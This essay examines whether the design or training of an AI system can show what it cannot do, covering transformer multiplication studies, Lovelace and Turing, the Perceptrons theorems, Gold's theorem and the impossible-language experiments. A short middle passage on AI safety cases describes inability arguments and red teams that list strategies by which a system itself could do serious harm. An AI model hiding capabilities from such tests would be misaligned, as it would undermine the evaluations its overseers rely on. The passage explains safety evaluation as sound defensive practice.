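# Inferring what an AI system cannot do from how it is trained or formally described

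## The inference from how a system works to what it cannot do

People often infer what an artificial intelligence system cannot do from a description of how it works. Some argue that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot plan because it only predicts the next word. Others argue that it cannot solve problems that take more steps than its network's fixed number of layers, or that it cannot surpass people because it learned by imitating them. The premise can concern the architecture (the design of the network), the training objective (the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve), the training data, or the way the model generates its output. The conclusion concerns a capability, meaning a task that a system can perform to a stated standard under conditions such as time, tools and number of attempts. People reason in a similar way about markets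 from descriptions of the traders, and about organisations from descriptions of their members and rules.

Some of these inferences are sound. An n-gram model, an early kind of language model, picks each word based only on the n − 1 words before it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) gives the example that, for any fixed n, such a model cannot add two arbitrary integers. When the numbers are too long to fit in those n − 1 words, the model does not have access to digits it needs, and more training does not change that. The argument works because it identifies something the task requires and shows that the system lacks it.

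Many popular versions of this inference commit what *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the "Redescription Fallacy". They conclude that a system lacks some cognitive capacity because its operations can also be described more plainly, as statistics, linear algebra or next-word prediction. A piano can be described as hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. The plain description also cannot explain what a particular model is good at, because it fits models with different abilities. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, 2024) gives the example of two models that both work by next-word prediction, one of which answers questions about 1970s baseball very well and questions about whisking an egg badly.

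### How developers train and use a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Current models are transformers, which are neural networks with a fixed number of layers. One pass of the input through those layers, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, developers feed the network a very large body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model.

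Developers then continue training the same parameters. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole outputs, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The score may come from human raters or a program that checks the answer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against thinking of this later training as a removable filter over a neutral core, because it changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

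A decoding rule generates text by picking one token at a time from the model's probabilities, either the most probable token or a random draw. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again. A model can therefore generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and use them as input before it answers. A commercial product adds tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and feeds their results back to the model as text.

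So it matters which stage a premise describes. "It was trained to predict human text" is true of a base model, but describes only part of the training of a model that has also undergone reinforcement learning. "It has a fixed number of layers" limits one forward pass, but a model makes a thousand passes to write a thousand tokens. "Next-token prediction" can mean either a training method or generating text one token at a time. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates the two and faults critics for blaming them interchangeably for the same failures.

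### Representable, learnable, shown in use

People who say that a language model cannot do a task, such as multiplication, might mean that the task is not representable, not learnable, or not shown in use. A task is representable if some setting of the model's parameters would perform it. It is learnable if training on a feasible amount of data and computation would find such a setting. It is shown in use if the trained model performs it under the conditions of some test.

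Take the multiplication of two four-digit numbers, without tools or written working. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, then digit $k$ of the product is

$$c_k = \Big(\sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}\Big) \bmod 10$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column. The carry depends on everything to its right, so a digit in the middle of the answer draws on many pairs of input digits at once.

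Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 multiplication problems and their answers. It got about 1% of the products right, and a twelve-layer model did no better. The same two-layer network reached 100% when the training examples at first included the written working and the researchers removed a few more tokens of it at each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer remained. It also reached 99% with no written working at all, when they added a second training signal that made the network keep track of the running sum in each column. Someone who had seen only the early failures might well have concluded that the architecture was at fault.

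So the network could represent a solution, but ordinary training failed to find it. The network learned the outer digits early and stalled on the middle ones. "Learnable" always means learnable by a particular procedure, and here a modest change of procedure took the network from almost total failure to success.

These successes hold for numbers of one fixed length. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, accepts that transformers have the capacity to multiply numbers of fixed length and examines longer numbers. Wei laid the digits out on a two-dimensional grid and built a network with 321 parameters that repeatedly applies one local rule. After training on numbers of two to six bits, it correctly multiplied every tested pair, up to 4,096 bits. A transformer given the same grid fitted each step perfectly but failed on longer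 numbers. Multiplying numbers of any length is harder than multiplying four-digit numbers, and a conclusion about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

Whether a capability shows in use depends on a good deal besides the parameters:

- The decoding rule matters. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), only a minority of the training examples (10% or 25%, for instance) contained the worked steps of a multiplication. After next-token training the model scored about 0% when it always took the most probable token. In some runs, random draws from the model gave correct answers at roughly the rate at which worked examples occurred in the data. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100%.
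- So does the number of attempts. On six-digit multiplication in base 7, the model R1-14B solved 14% of problems at the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts, according to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026).
- Written reasoning can help or hurt. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini 3 on elementary number tasks. With unusually long numbers, extended reasoning raised its accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0%, at about 21 times the tokens. With numbers of ordinary length, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%.

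A model with a calculator only has to pass it the right numbers, because the calculator does the arithmetic exactly. A failed test is therefore weak evidence for "cannot", unless the testers have tried hard to make the model succeed. A proof that a task is not representable is much stronger evidence, because no amount of data can overcome that limit, but it applies only to the architecture and mode of use it describes.

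### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The inference is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it would carry out any process that people knew how to instruct it to perform. She was guarding against exaggerated ideas of the machine. She also pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided someone knew the series of operations.

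Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea that machines could think. He first cited the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had observed that her words do not imply that no machine could ever "think for itself", only that the machines of the time did not seem to have this property. Turing went further and suggested that the Analytical Engine might have had it, because the engine was universal. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, so could Babbage's. Lovelace's description of the mechanism was correct, but it did not settle whether the engine could originate anything.

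Some critics restated the objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines surprised him frequently. He attributed the contrary view to the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. This seems to me the most useful point in the exchange, because it explains why a complete and accurate account of a machine's rules can leave its abilities unknown. Someone still has to work out the consequences, as in the n-gram argument about addition.

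Turing also noticed how easily people treat the limits of current equipment as limits of all machines. He thought the complaint that machines lacked diversity of behaviour was really about storage, since until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. He proposed programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. The programmer would specify the learning process without needing to know how to specify each thing the machine learns. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. His reply shows that Lovelace's premise does not imply that machines cannot originate anything, but it does not establish that any machine will.

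### Five kinds of "cannot"

Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they assert, using the theory of computation:

- *Uncomputable.* No computer could produce human-level language. Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems belongs here.
- *Intractable.* A computer could do it in principle, but the computation would take impossibly long. Jerry Fodor argued along these lines from the "frame problem", a puzzle in reasoning about what an action changes and what it leaves alone.
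- *Unlearnable.* A fast enough program exists, but a language model could not find it from a feasible amount of data.
- *Not representable.* No setting of the model's parameters would do it. Guerzhoy puts the "stochastic parrots" argument here, reading it as a comparison with n-gram models.
- *Category error.* Human language is not a computational process at all, so a computer is the wrong sort of thing to perform it.

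For the first two kinds, Guerzhoy also distinguishes "is" from "may be", because a claim that uses "may be" is only a conjecture and doesn't need the proof that "is" requires.

The main finding is that many arguments about what AI systems cannot do are claims about learning, even when they sound stronger. Yann LeCun has argued that human-level language needs a world model, an internal model of how the world behaves, and that language models have none. Large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so Guerzhoy takes the question to be whether training on text would produce a world model, rather than whether a network could contain one. Guerzhoy interprets Judea Pearl's argument that such systems cannot reason about interventions in the same way.

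The finding results partly from Guerzhoy's convention of treating any claim that a model lacks some computable mechanism as, by default, a claim about learnability. I still think the convention is mostly right, and it matters in practice because what a system can learn depends on the data, the amount of computation and the training method, all of which developers keep changing. Guerzhoy also reports that even the arguments that can be stated precisely are far from proven, usually because cognitive science has not clearly defined the human ability in question or because the available theorems concern only the worst case.

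### Why people want such limits

If a limit on what an AI system can do followed from its design, forecasters could rule out some futures, and policymakers could write a rule that would not need rewriting with each new model. Some institutions already write as though they had found such a limit. Lin quotes policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, current in April 2026, which describe language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that the phrase treats such thinking as all or nothing and names no task on which anyone could check the claim.

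The stakes are higher in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). One way to make a safety case for AI is an inability argument, which *Safety Cases* (2024) defines as showing that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version that breaks the claim down into several dangerous capabilities and offers evidence that the system lacks each one.

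That evidence comes from tests. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists strategies that users or the system itself could use to do serious harm. Developers then fine-tune the model on proxy tasks for those strategies and see whether it still fails. The argument assumes that fine-tuning brings out any ability the model has, that the system will not gain the ability later, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI are. *Safety Cases* concedes that the last assumption could be difficult to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything.

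A proof from the architecture would close that gap, since it would also cover the strategies nobody thought of. Developers generally have no such proof because, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, engineers do not specify the capabilities of these systems line by line and only discover them after training. An inability argument is therefore a claim about what a model has shown in use, and it is stronger when someone has made a serious effort to get the model to succeed.

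In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) compares the usual sceptical argument about the future of language models to the observation that nobody will reach the moon by building taller towers or better hot-air balloons. Physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail, but Carlini finds no such law for language models, only a series of predictions about what they would not be able to do. Some of those predictions had already partly failed by March 2025, including the claim that a model could never produce anything better than its training data. Carlini had made one too, believing around 2021 that next-token training would not yield coherent text beyond a few paragraphs. Carlini asks sceptics to commit in advance to a specific capability that would change their minds if a model achieved it.

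This is good advice, though the contrast with physics is a little too sharp. The n-gram argument is a proof, and mathematicians have also proved things about transformers. But usually no one has shown that the theorem applies to the system people care about. A run of failed predictions also doesn't show that no limit exists. Carlini still expected something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth, though he said he had no idea what it would be.

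### Four questions

The premise may not describe the system that the conclusion is about. SAGE's policy warns that some models have training data only up to a certain year and may therefore have incomplete knowledge. That is true of a model's parameters, but a product that searches the web before it answers is a different system. Lin suggests asking whether the product in question does so.

A theorem that some problems of a given type are hard leaves open whether a particular one is. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy objects that one claimed proof that human-like AI is unlearnable covers an arbitrary distribution of situations and behaviours, although the claim was about the human distribution.

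The inference can fail when the premise and the conclusion use different success criteria. The small transformer that got 1% of the products right got about 81% of the individual digits right. Bai and colleagues also count a much larger model that levelled off at 95% as a failure. That is reasonable in a study of exact algorithms, but it would be odd evidence that the model cannot multiply. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of impossibility results as guidance for safety and policy researchers, and concludes that the ones from formal logic rule out 100% guarantees of security. A system without such a guarantee can still work nearly all the time.

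The argument may prove too much. If "it is only next-token prediction" rules out thought, then "it is only neurons firing" should rule it out in people. Guerzhoy raises the same problem for arguments from computational complexity, which normally assume that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers are quick to check). If no physical process could tractably produce a system with human-level language, that would also apply to the physical processes that produced people. Anyone who accepts the argument must therefore either give up the assumption that P ≠ NP or believe that human beings are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident.

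## Perceptrons: a proof about one machine applied to its successors

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify images. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of theorems about what perceptrons can and cannot do. The theorems are correct, but many researchers took them to show that neural networks in general were a dead end, including networks with more layers than the ones in the proofs.

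### A weighted vote over partial tests

A perceptron looks at a grid of points, its retina, in which each point is on or off. The points that are on make up a figure, $X$. The machine runs many partial tests on the figure, each of which looks at some of the points and returns 1 or 0. It multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. Minsky and Papert, in *Perceptrons*, write this as

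$$\psi(X) = 1 \text{ if and only if } \sum_{\varphi} \alpha_\varphi\,\varphi(X) > \theta$$

where each $\varphi$ is a partial test, $\alpha_\varphi$ is its weight and $\theta$ is the threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold, and leaves the partial tests alone.

Under this definition, a perceptron with no limit on its partial tests could do any task, because a single test could do the whole task and the vote would just repeat its result. Minsky and Papert therefore studied perceptrons with limited tests. The *order* of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any of its tests uses, and the order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can do it. In a *diameter-limited* perceptron, the points each test uses must all lie within a circle of some fixed size.

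Some tasks that seem to involve the whole figure have a low order. A figure is not convex if there is a gap on the straight line between two of its points. Tests that look at three points at a time are enough to find such a gap, however large the retina is.

Researchers already knew that the perceptron's learning rule would find a correct set of weights after finitely many corrections if one existed. The open question was which tasks had such weights. Minsky and Papert remarked in an earlier paper, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing about this.

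### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single threshold unit, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two inputs, could do it. The four possible inputs give four requirements:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{neither on:}\quad & 0 \le \theta\\
\text{first on:}\quad & w_1 > \theta\\
\text{second on:}\quad & w_2 > \theta\\
\text{both on:}\quad & w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
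\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. That contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a network in which the hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit gives each input a weight of 1 and the hidden unit a weight of −2, so its total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Its threshold is 0.5, so it fires only when exactly one input is on.

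A perceptron, as Minsky and Papert define it, can compute exclusive-or, although people often say they proved it cannot. One of its partial tests may depend on both inputs, as in the weighted vote $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, which *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) derives as an example. Exclusive-or has order 2, while the main theorems are about tasks whose order keeps growing as the retina gets larger.

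### Parity and connectedness

Parity extends exclusive-or to any number of points. The task is to say whether the number of points that are on is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that on a retina of $n$ points parity has order $n$, so at least one partial test has to look at every point. The proof, which Liu sets out in modern notation, has four steps:

1. Replace the partial tests with masks. A mask returns 1 when every point in some chosen set is on. Any test that looks at $k$ points is a weighted sum of masks of at most $k$ points, so this does not raise the order.
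2. Rearranging the points does not change how many are on. Averaging the weights over all rearrangements therefore gives a perceptron that still works, and in which all masks of the same size have the same weight.
3. If $t$ points are on, the number of masks of size $i$ that return 1 is $\binom{t}{i}$. The total is then $f(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} b_i \binom{t}{i}$, where $b_i$ is the weight of a mask of size $i$. This is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $k$.
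4. As $t$ rises from 0 to $n$, the right answer switches between no and yes $n$ times, so $f$ must cross the threshold $n$ times. A polynomial of degree $k$ can cross a fixed level at most $k$ times, so $k$ is at least $n$.

A perceptron with masks of every size can represent parity, but it cannot learn it in practice. Liu calculates that the learning rule, starting from weights of zero, needs at least $2^n/n$ corrections for a retina of $n$ points, which is about 36 million for 30 points.

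Minsky and Papert use four figures to show that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. In one suitable set, each figure has three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go to the top bar, the bottom bar is loose and the figure is disconnected. Moving either link alone to the bottom bar connects all three bars. Moving both leaves the top bar loose, so the figure is disconnected.

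If the bars are much longer than the diameter limit, no partial test can cover both ends. When both links are at the top, the total must be at or below the threshold. Moving the left link must raise the total above the threshold, and only tests near the left end can contribute to that increase. The same holds for the right link and the tests near the right end. When both links move, each group of tests gets the same input as when its own link moved alone, so both increases occur and the total is higher still. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

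A perceptron whose partial tests are limited in number of points, instead of in diameter, still cannot detect connectedness once the retina is large enough. According to Minsky and Papert, detecting it on a retina of 100 by 100 points (with opposite edges joined) requires partial tests that each depend on many hundreds of points.

### What more layers change

These proofs assume that a single vote over limited tests produces the final answer, so they don't apply to a network that can process the results further. To compute parity, such a network can apply the small exclusive-or network to pairs of points, then to pairs of the answers, and so on. With 10,000 points this takes 14 rounds, and no unit ever has more than three inputs.

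A network without loops can detect connectedness in about as many rounds. It first builds a table that marks which pairs of "on" points are neighbours, counting each point as its own neighbour. It then marks every pair $(i, j)$ for which some point $k$ is marked with both $i$ and $j$, an operation known as squaring the adjacency matrix. The table now marks all pairs joined by a path of at most two steps, and further rounds extend this to four steps, then eight. About $\log_2 n$ rounds find every connected pair, which again means 14 for 10,000 points. Each round needs two layers of threshold units, so about thirty layers are enough. The method is wasteful, at roughly a trillion units per round, but it shows that the number of layers can grow much more slowly than the number of points.

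Minsky and Papert knew that more layers made a difference. In their last chapter, which Liu quotes at length, they point out that one could build a universal computer entirely from threshold units. They also state a result that does extend to multilayer networks: a loop-free network with a limit on the order at every layer can still compute only tasks of limited order. This holds for a fixed number of layers. If each unit takes $k$ inputs, a unit in layer $L$ can depend on at most $k^L$ points, so a designer can avoid the limit by adding layers as the retina grows.

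### From "sterile" to back-propagation

Minsky and Papert conjectured that multilayer networks had poor prospects. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's attractive features, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to these networks. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". Their theorems gave this judgment little support, since they do not address whether a deeper network could learn.

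Two years later, Minsky and Papert (1971) made a stronger statement in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that almost nothing was known about the abilities of machines whose partial tests are themselves threshold units, which amounts to a network with one hidden layer, but they believed such a machine could do little more than a low-order perceptron. Parity is a counterexample. A network can compute it with $n$ hidden units, the first of which fires if at least one point is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. If the output unit gives them weights of +1 and −1 in turn, its total is 1 when an odd number of points are on and 0 when an even number are.

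The practical obstacle was training, because when a multilayer network gives a wrong answer, it is hard to know which hidden weights to change. Threshold units make this harder. Their output jumps between 0 and 1, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the answer. In 1986 David Rumelhart and his colleagues popularised a solution called back-propagation, which uses units that respond smoothly. It works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, to calculate how the error would change with each weight. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts every weight in small steps in the direction that reduces the error. Rumelhart's group trained a network to compute exclusive-or and concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer learning had been misplaced.

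Minsky and Papert were not persuaded, and in the book's 1988 edition they predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up, because training would get stuck, need enormous weights or take too long. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) noted that the exclusive-or network had needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle to learn a task with four cases. He thought the new theories might rest "on quicksand", because they relied on toy problems and no one had shown that the results would hold at a realistic size.

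The complaint about the evidence was fair in 1988, but the prediction that the method would not scale was wrong. Developers now train transformers with billions of parameters by gradient descent, using back-propagation to compute the gradients. The difficulties Minsky and Papert named were real. For example, the small transformer that Bai and colleagues trained on multiplication got stuck even though a solution existed. But trouble on particular tasks did not stop the method from scaling in general, and researchers often found ways around it.

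### How the proofs became a verdict

Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, argues that the book did not by itself determine what happened to neural networks. The limitations were already known. Rosenblatt had listed them in 1962, and counted separating a figure from its background among the "most baffling impediments" to progress. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to illustrate the weakness of single-layer networks. Hawkins explained that more layers would remove this weakness, but that nobody had a general way to train multilayer networks.

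The field was also shrinking before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University spent years trying to train networks with several adjustable layers but "never succeeded", Widrow told Olazaran. By about 1965 the group was moving to adaptive filters for antennas, where its learning rule for a single unit worked very well. Another group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran short of money and ideas at about the same time. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, and switched to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Rosenblatt carried on, but he had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared, according to Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research.

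Given these dates, the book cannot have killed a thriving field. Minsky and Papert's arguments may still have contributed to the decline, because Minsky had been making them at conferences since the late 1950s, and Olazaran thinks they had already done damage by the mid-1960s. The failure to train multilayer networks seems to have mattered at least as much. Both Stanford groups described it as a central problem, and it would have existed without any theorem about parity.

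Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to the book in 1970. He objected that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as the finished structure, when researchers had regarded it as "a temporary handhold". Block also questioned the choice of tasks, since people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or which of the two spiral patterns on the book's cover is connected. Rosenblatt wanted a model of human perception, so a machine that failed at the same tasks as people was no disappointment to him. Minsky and Papert wanted to know what a kind of computation could do exactly, on a retina of any size. By that standard the failures were serious, especially since Minsky and Papert could show that an ordinary serial computer detects connectedness with very little memory.

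Block's reply did not prevail. The official reading became that the proofs had shown neural networks to be a hopeless approach. In a 1996 paper, Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority. Once most researchers and the main military funder had chosen symbolic methods, few people had a reason to ask which machines the theorems covered. In his thesis, Olazaran goes further and says that nothing in Minsky and Papert's case was intrinsically compelling. That is fair as a comment on the "sterile" conjecture and on how much parity should matter to someone studying vision, but anyone who accepts the definitions has to accept the proofs.

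Papert admitted that "some hostility" lay behind the research, and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money and effort going into what they saw as misleading applications. But he denied that they had tried to kill the field. He wrote that they had asked what networks were good for, instead of whether networks were good, and that more than half of the book consisted of findings in the perceptron's favour. He blamed the misreading on a habit in AI of looking for one universal mechanism, which led people to reject a mechanism altogether if it had any limit. This defends the theorems well, but it works less well for the 1971 report, in which he and Minsky extended their pessimism to machines about which, by their own account, almost nothing was known.

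## Proofs that learning from examples must fail

The perceptron theorems mainly concern what a machine can represent, but other proofs concern what it can learn. They start from the information a learner receives, usually a stream of examples, and conclude that no learner of any design could work out the rest. Adding layers helped with perceptrons, but it would not help if such a proof applied to language or human behaviour.

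### Gold's theorem and innate grammar

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold described language learning as a game. A language here is a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An opponent secretly picks one language from a class that the learner knows in advance, then lists its strings one at a time. The opponent can choose any order and repeat strings, but must eventually list every one. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It does not have to know that it has reached that point.

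Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and one infinite language. For example, the infinite language might contain all the strings a, aa, aaa and so on. The opponent begins by repeating a. The learner must eventually guess {a}, because that is the right answer if the opponent repeats a forever. Once it does, the opponent adds aa and alternates between the two strings until the learner guesses {a, aa}, then continues the same way with aaa. If the learner at some stage never makes the expected guess, it fails on a finite language. If it always makes the guess, the opponent ends up listing the whole infinite language while the learner guesses one wrong finite language after another.

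Although there are infinitely many finite languages, a learner can identify any of them by always guessing exactly the set of strings it has seen so far. Adding a single infinite language to the class makes the task impossible, because the learner can no longer tell when to generalise. If it generalises too early, no further example will show that its guess was too large. Labelling strings as "in" or "out" of the language would fix this. The learner could then go down a list of candidates and keep the first one that fits, since a labelled counterexample will eventually eliminate each wrong candidate.

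Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky used the theorem to argue for innate grammar. Children hear mostly grammatical sentences, and parents seldom correct their grammar. Even the simplest classes of grammar that linguists were studying contain all the finite languages and many infinite ones, so Gold's result covers them. Yet children learn to speak, so they must start with something that rules out most conceivable languages. On this view, they start with inborn knowledge of what human grammars are like.

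Gold had listed this as one of several possibilities. Children might also receive corrections that nobody had recognised, or the order in which they hear sentences might carry information. Even if the theorem shows that children need some restriction on what they consider, it doesn't show what that restriction is. Restrictions other than a grammar, such as a general preference for simple patterns or a limited memory, would also narrow the candidates.

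### Changing the rules of the game

Gold's opponent can order the examples to mislead the learner, which adults talking to children do not do. In 1969 James Horning studied a version in which the examples come at random from a probabilistic grammar, which gives each sentence a fixed chance of occurring. The absence of a sentence then becomes evidence. If a candidate grammar gives a sentence a 1% chance on each draw, and the sentence has not appeared in 1,000 draws, either the candidate is wrong or an event with a probability of about 1 in 23,000 has happened. Horning showed that a learner which weighs candidates this way will, with probability approaching one, settle on the right probabilistic context-free grammar (a kind that builds sentences out of nested phrases) without seeing any negative examples. His method searches through grammars one by one, which is far too slow to model a child,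 although Gold's theorem does not concern speed either.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's adversary but changed the learner's goal from identifying the language to producing, from some point on, new strings that belong to it. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, including the lists on which identification fails.

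The simplest example uses sets of whole numbers instead of sentences. The hidden set consists of evenly spaced numbers, which either start somewhere and go up forever or continue forever in both directions. If the learner has seen 4 and 10, the spacing must divide 6, so the set must also contain 16, 22, 28 and so on. The learner can output these numbers even if an opponent keeps it from ever finding out whether the set also extends downwards forever.

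The general method goes through a list of candidate languages, $L_1, L_2, L_3, \ldots$, and discards any that lack one of the examples seen so far. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a surviving language *critical* if every surviving language before it on the list contains it. Each critical language therefore lies inside the earlier critical ones. If a candidate before the true language, $K$, lacks part of $K$, the opponent must eventually list a string missing from that candidate, which is then discarded. Once all such candidates are gone, $K$ is critical and stays so. At step $t$ the learner looks at the first $t$ candidates, takes the last critical one, and outputs an unseen string from it. Once $t$ is large enough, that language is $K$ or lies inside $K$, so the string is valid.

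The method is safe because it keeps switching to smaller languages, so it can end up generating from a very narrow part of $K$. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that this still counts as success, because the definition lets the learner leave out valid strings forever. Under that definition, a person who could only produce sentences about the weather would succeed. The result therefore fits what people want from a text generator better than what linguists want to explain in children, who also learn to recognise ungrammatical sentences.

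The theorem also doesn't specify how many examples the learner will need. For a finite list of languages, there is a fixed number of examples after which generation always works. For an infinite list, as *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes, the number can depend on the language and on the order of the examples. Gold's negative result and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive one therefore share a weakness as guides to real systems, which have to learn from limited data.

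### Impossible languages

If people can learn human languages only because something restricts what they consider, then a learner without that restriction should find languages unlike human ones just as easy to learn. Chomsky and several other linguists have said this about language models. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that such systems are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". The objection is unusual because it faults the models for being able to learn too much. Those who raised it concluded that language models can teach us nothing about human language.

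Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, noted that there was very little experimental evidence for the claim, and tested it. They altered a body of English text in ways that no human language seems to follow, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 small, an early transformer language model, on each version:

- In the *shuffle* languages, the words of each sentence change places. In one version the new order is random each time. In another it is a fixed scramble that depends only on the length of the sentence.
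- In the *reverse* languages, all or part of each sentence runs backwards.
- In the *hop* languages, the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural appears four words (or four tokens) after the verb. A speaker would have to count words, which linguists generally consider impossible as a rule of grammar.

The researchers measured perplexity on text the model had not seen. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each token, so lower is better. Among the shuffle languages, ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training, and the most thorough scrambles had the highest. The differences were small for the reverse languages and very small for the hop languages. A closer test of the hop languages showed that the models learned to put the marker four words later, but less well than they learned the normal position.

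GPT-2's worse performance on the random shuffle is weak evidence that it prefers some languages to others, because shuffling adds unpredictability that no learner could remove. Even a learner with no preference would do worse on it. The fixed scramble is a fairer test because it loses no information, so a perfect predictor would predict the scrambled sentences exactly as well as the originals. GPT-2 still did worse on them, so it does have a preference. Kallini and colleagues suggest that it favours languages in which words that help predict each other are close together.

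Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with English and eight other languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. In most cases GPT-2 learned the altered version as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily. Perplexity differed much more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions, so it did not separate the possible languages from the impossible ones. Some of the alterations were mild. One only swaps the first and third tokens of each sentence, which is probably easy for a model to learn. But that supports their point, because a rule can be easy for a transformer to learn even if no human language uses it.

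Altering the language seems to affect larger models even less. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained several models on altered English and compared their perplexity with that on ordinary English. The table gives the increase in perplexity for four of the alterations.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
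|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed scramble by length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Part of sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the shrinking gaps to scale. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text before they were given the altered English. They may have needed to learn only how to undo the alteration, much as an English speaker can learn to read words backwards. Within the Qwen family, where every model had this earlier training, a 28-fold increase in size reduced the gap for the fixed scramble only from 21.8% to 17.0%.

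So the claim that language models learn all these languages equally well is false, but it is close to true for several languages that no human community speaks. This matters to anyone who wants to use a language model as a theory of how children learn. It matters much less for judging what the model can do, since a system can be good at both English and backwards English.

### The Ingenia theorem

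van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much broader claim. They say they have proved that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data about human behaviour. Guerzhoy treats this as the model case of a claim about learnability.

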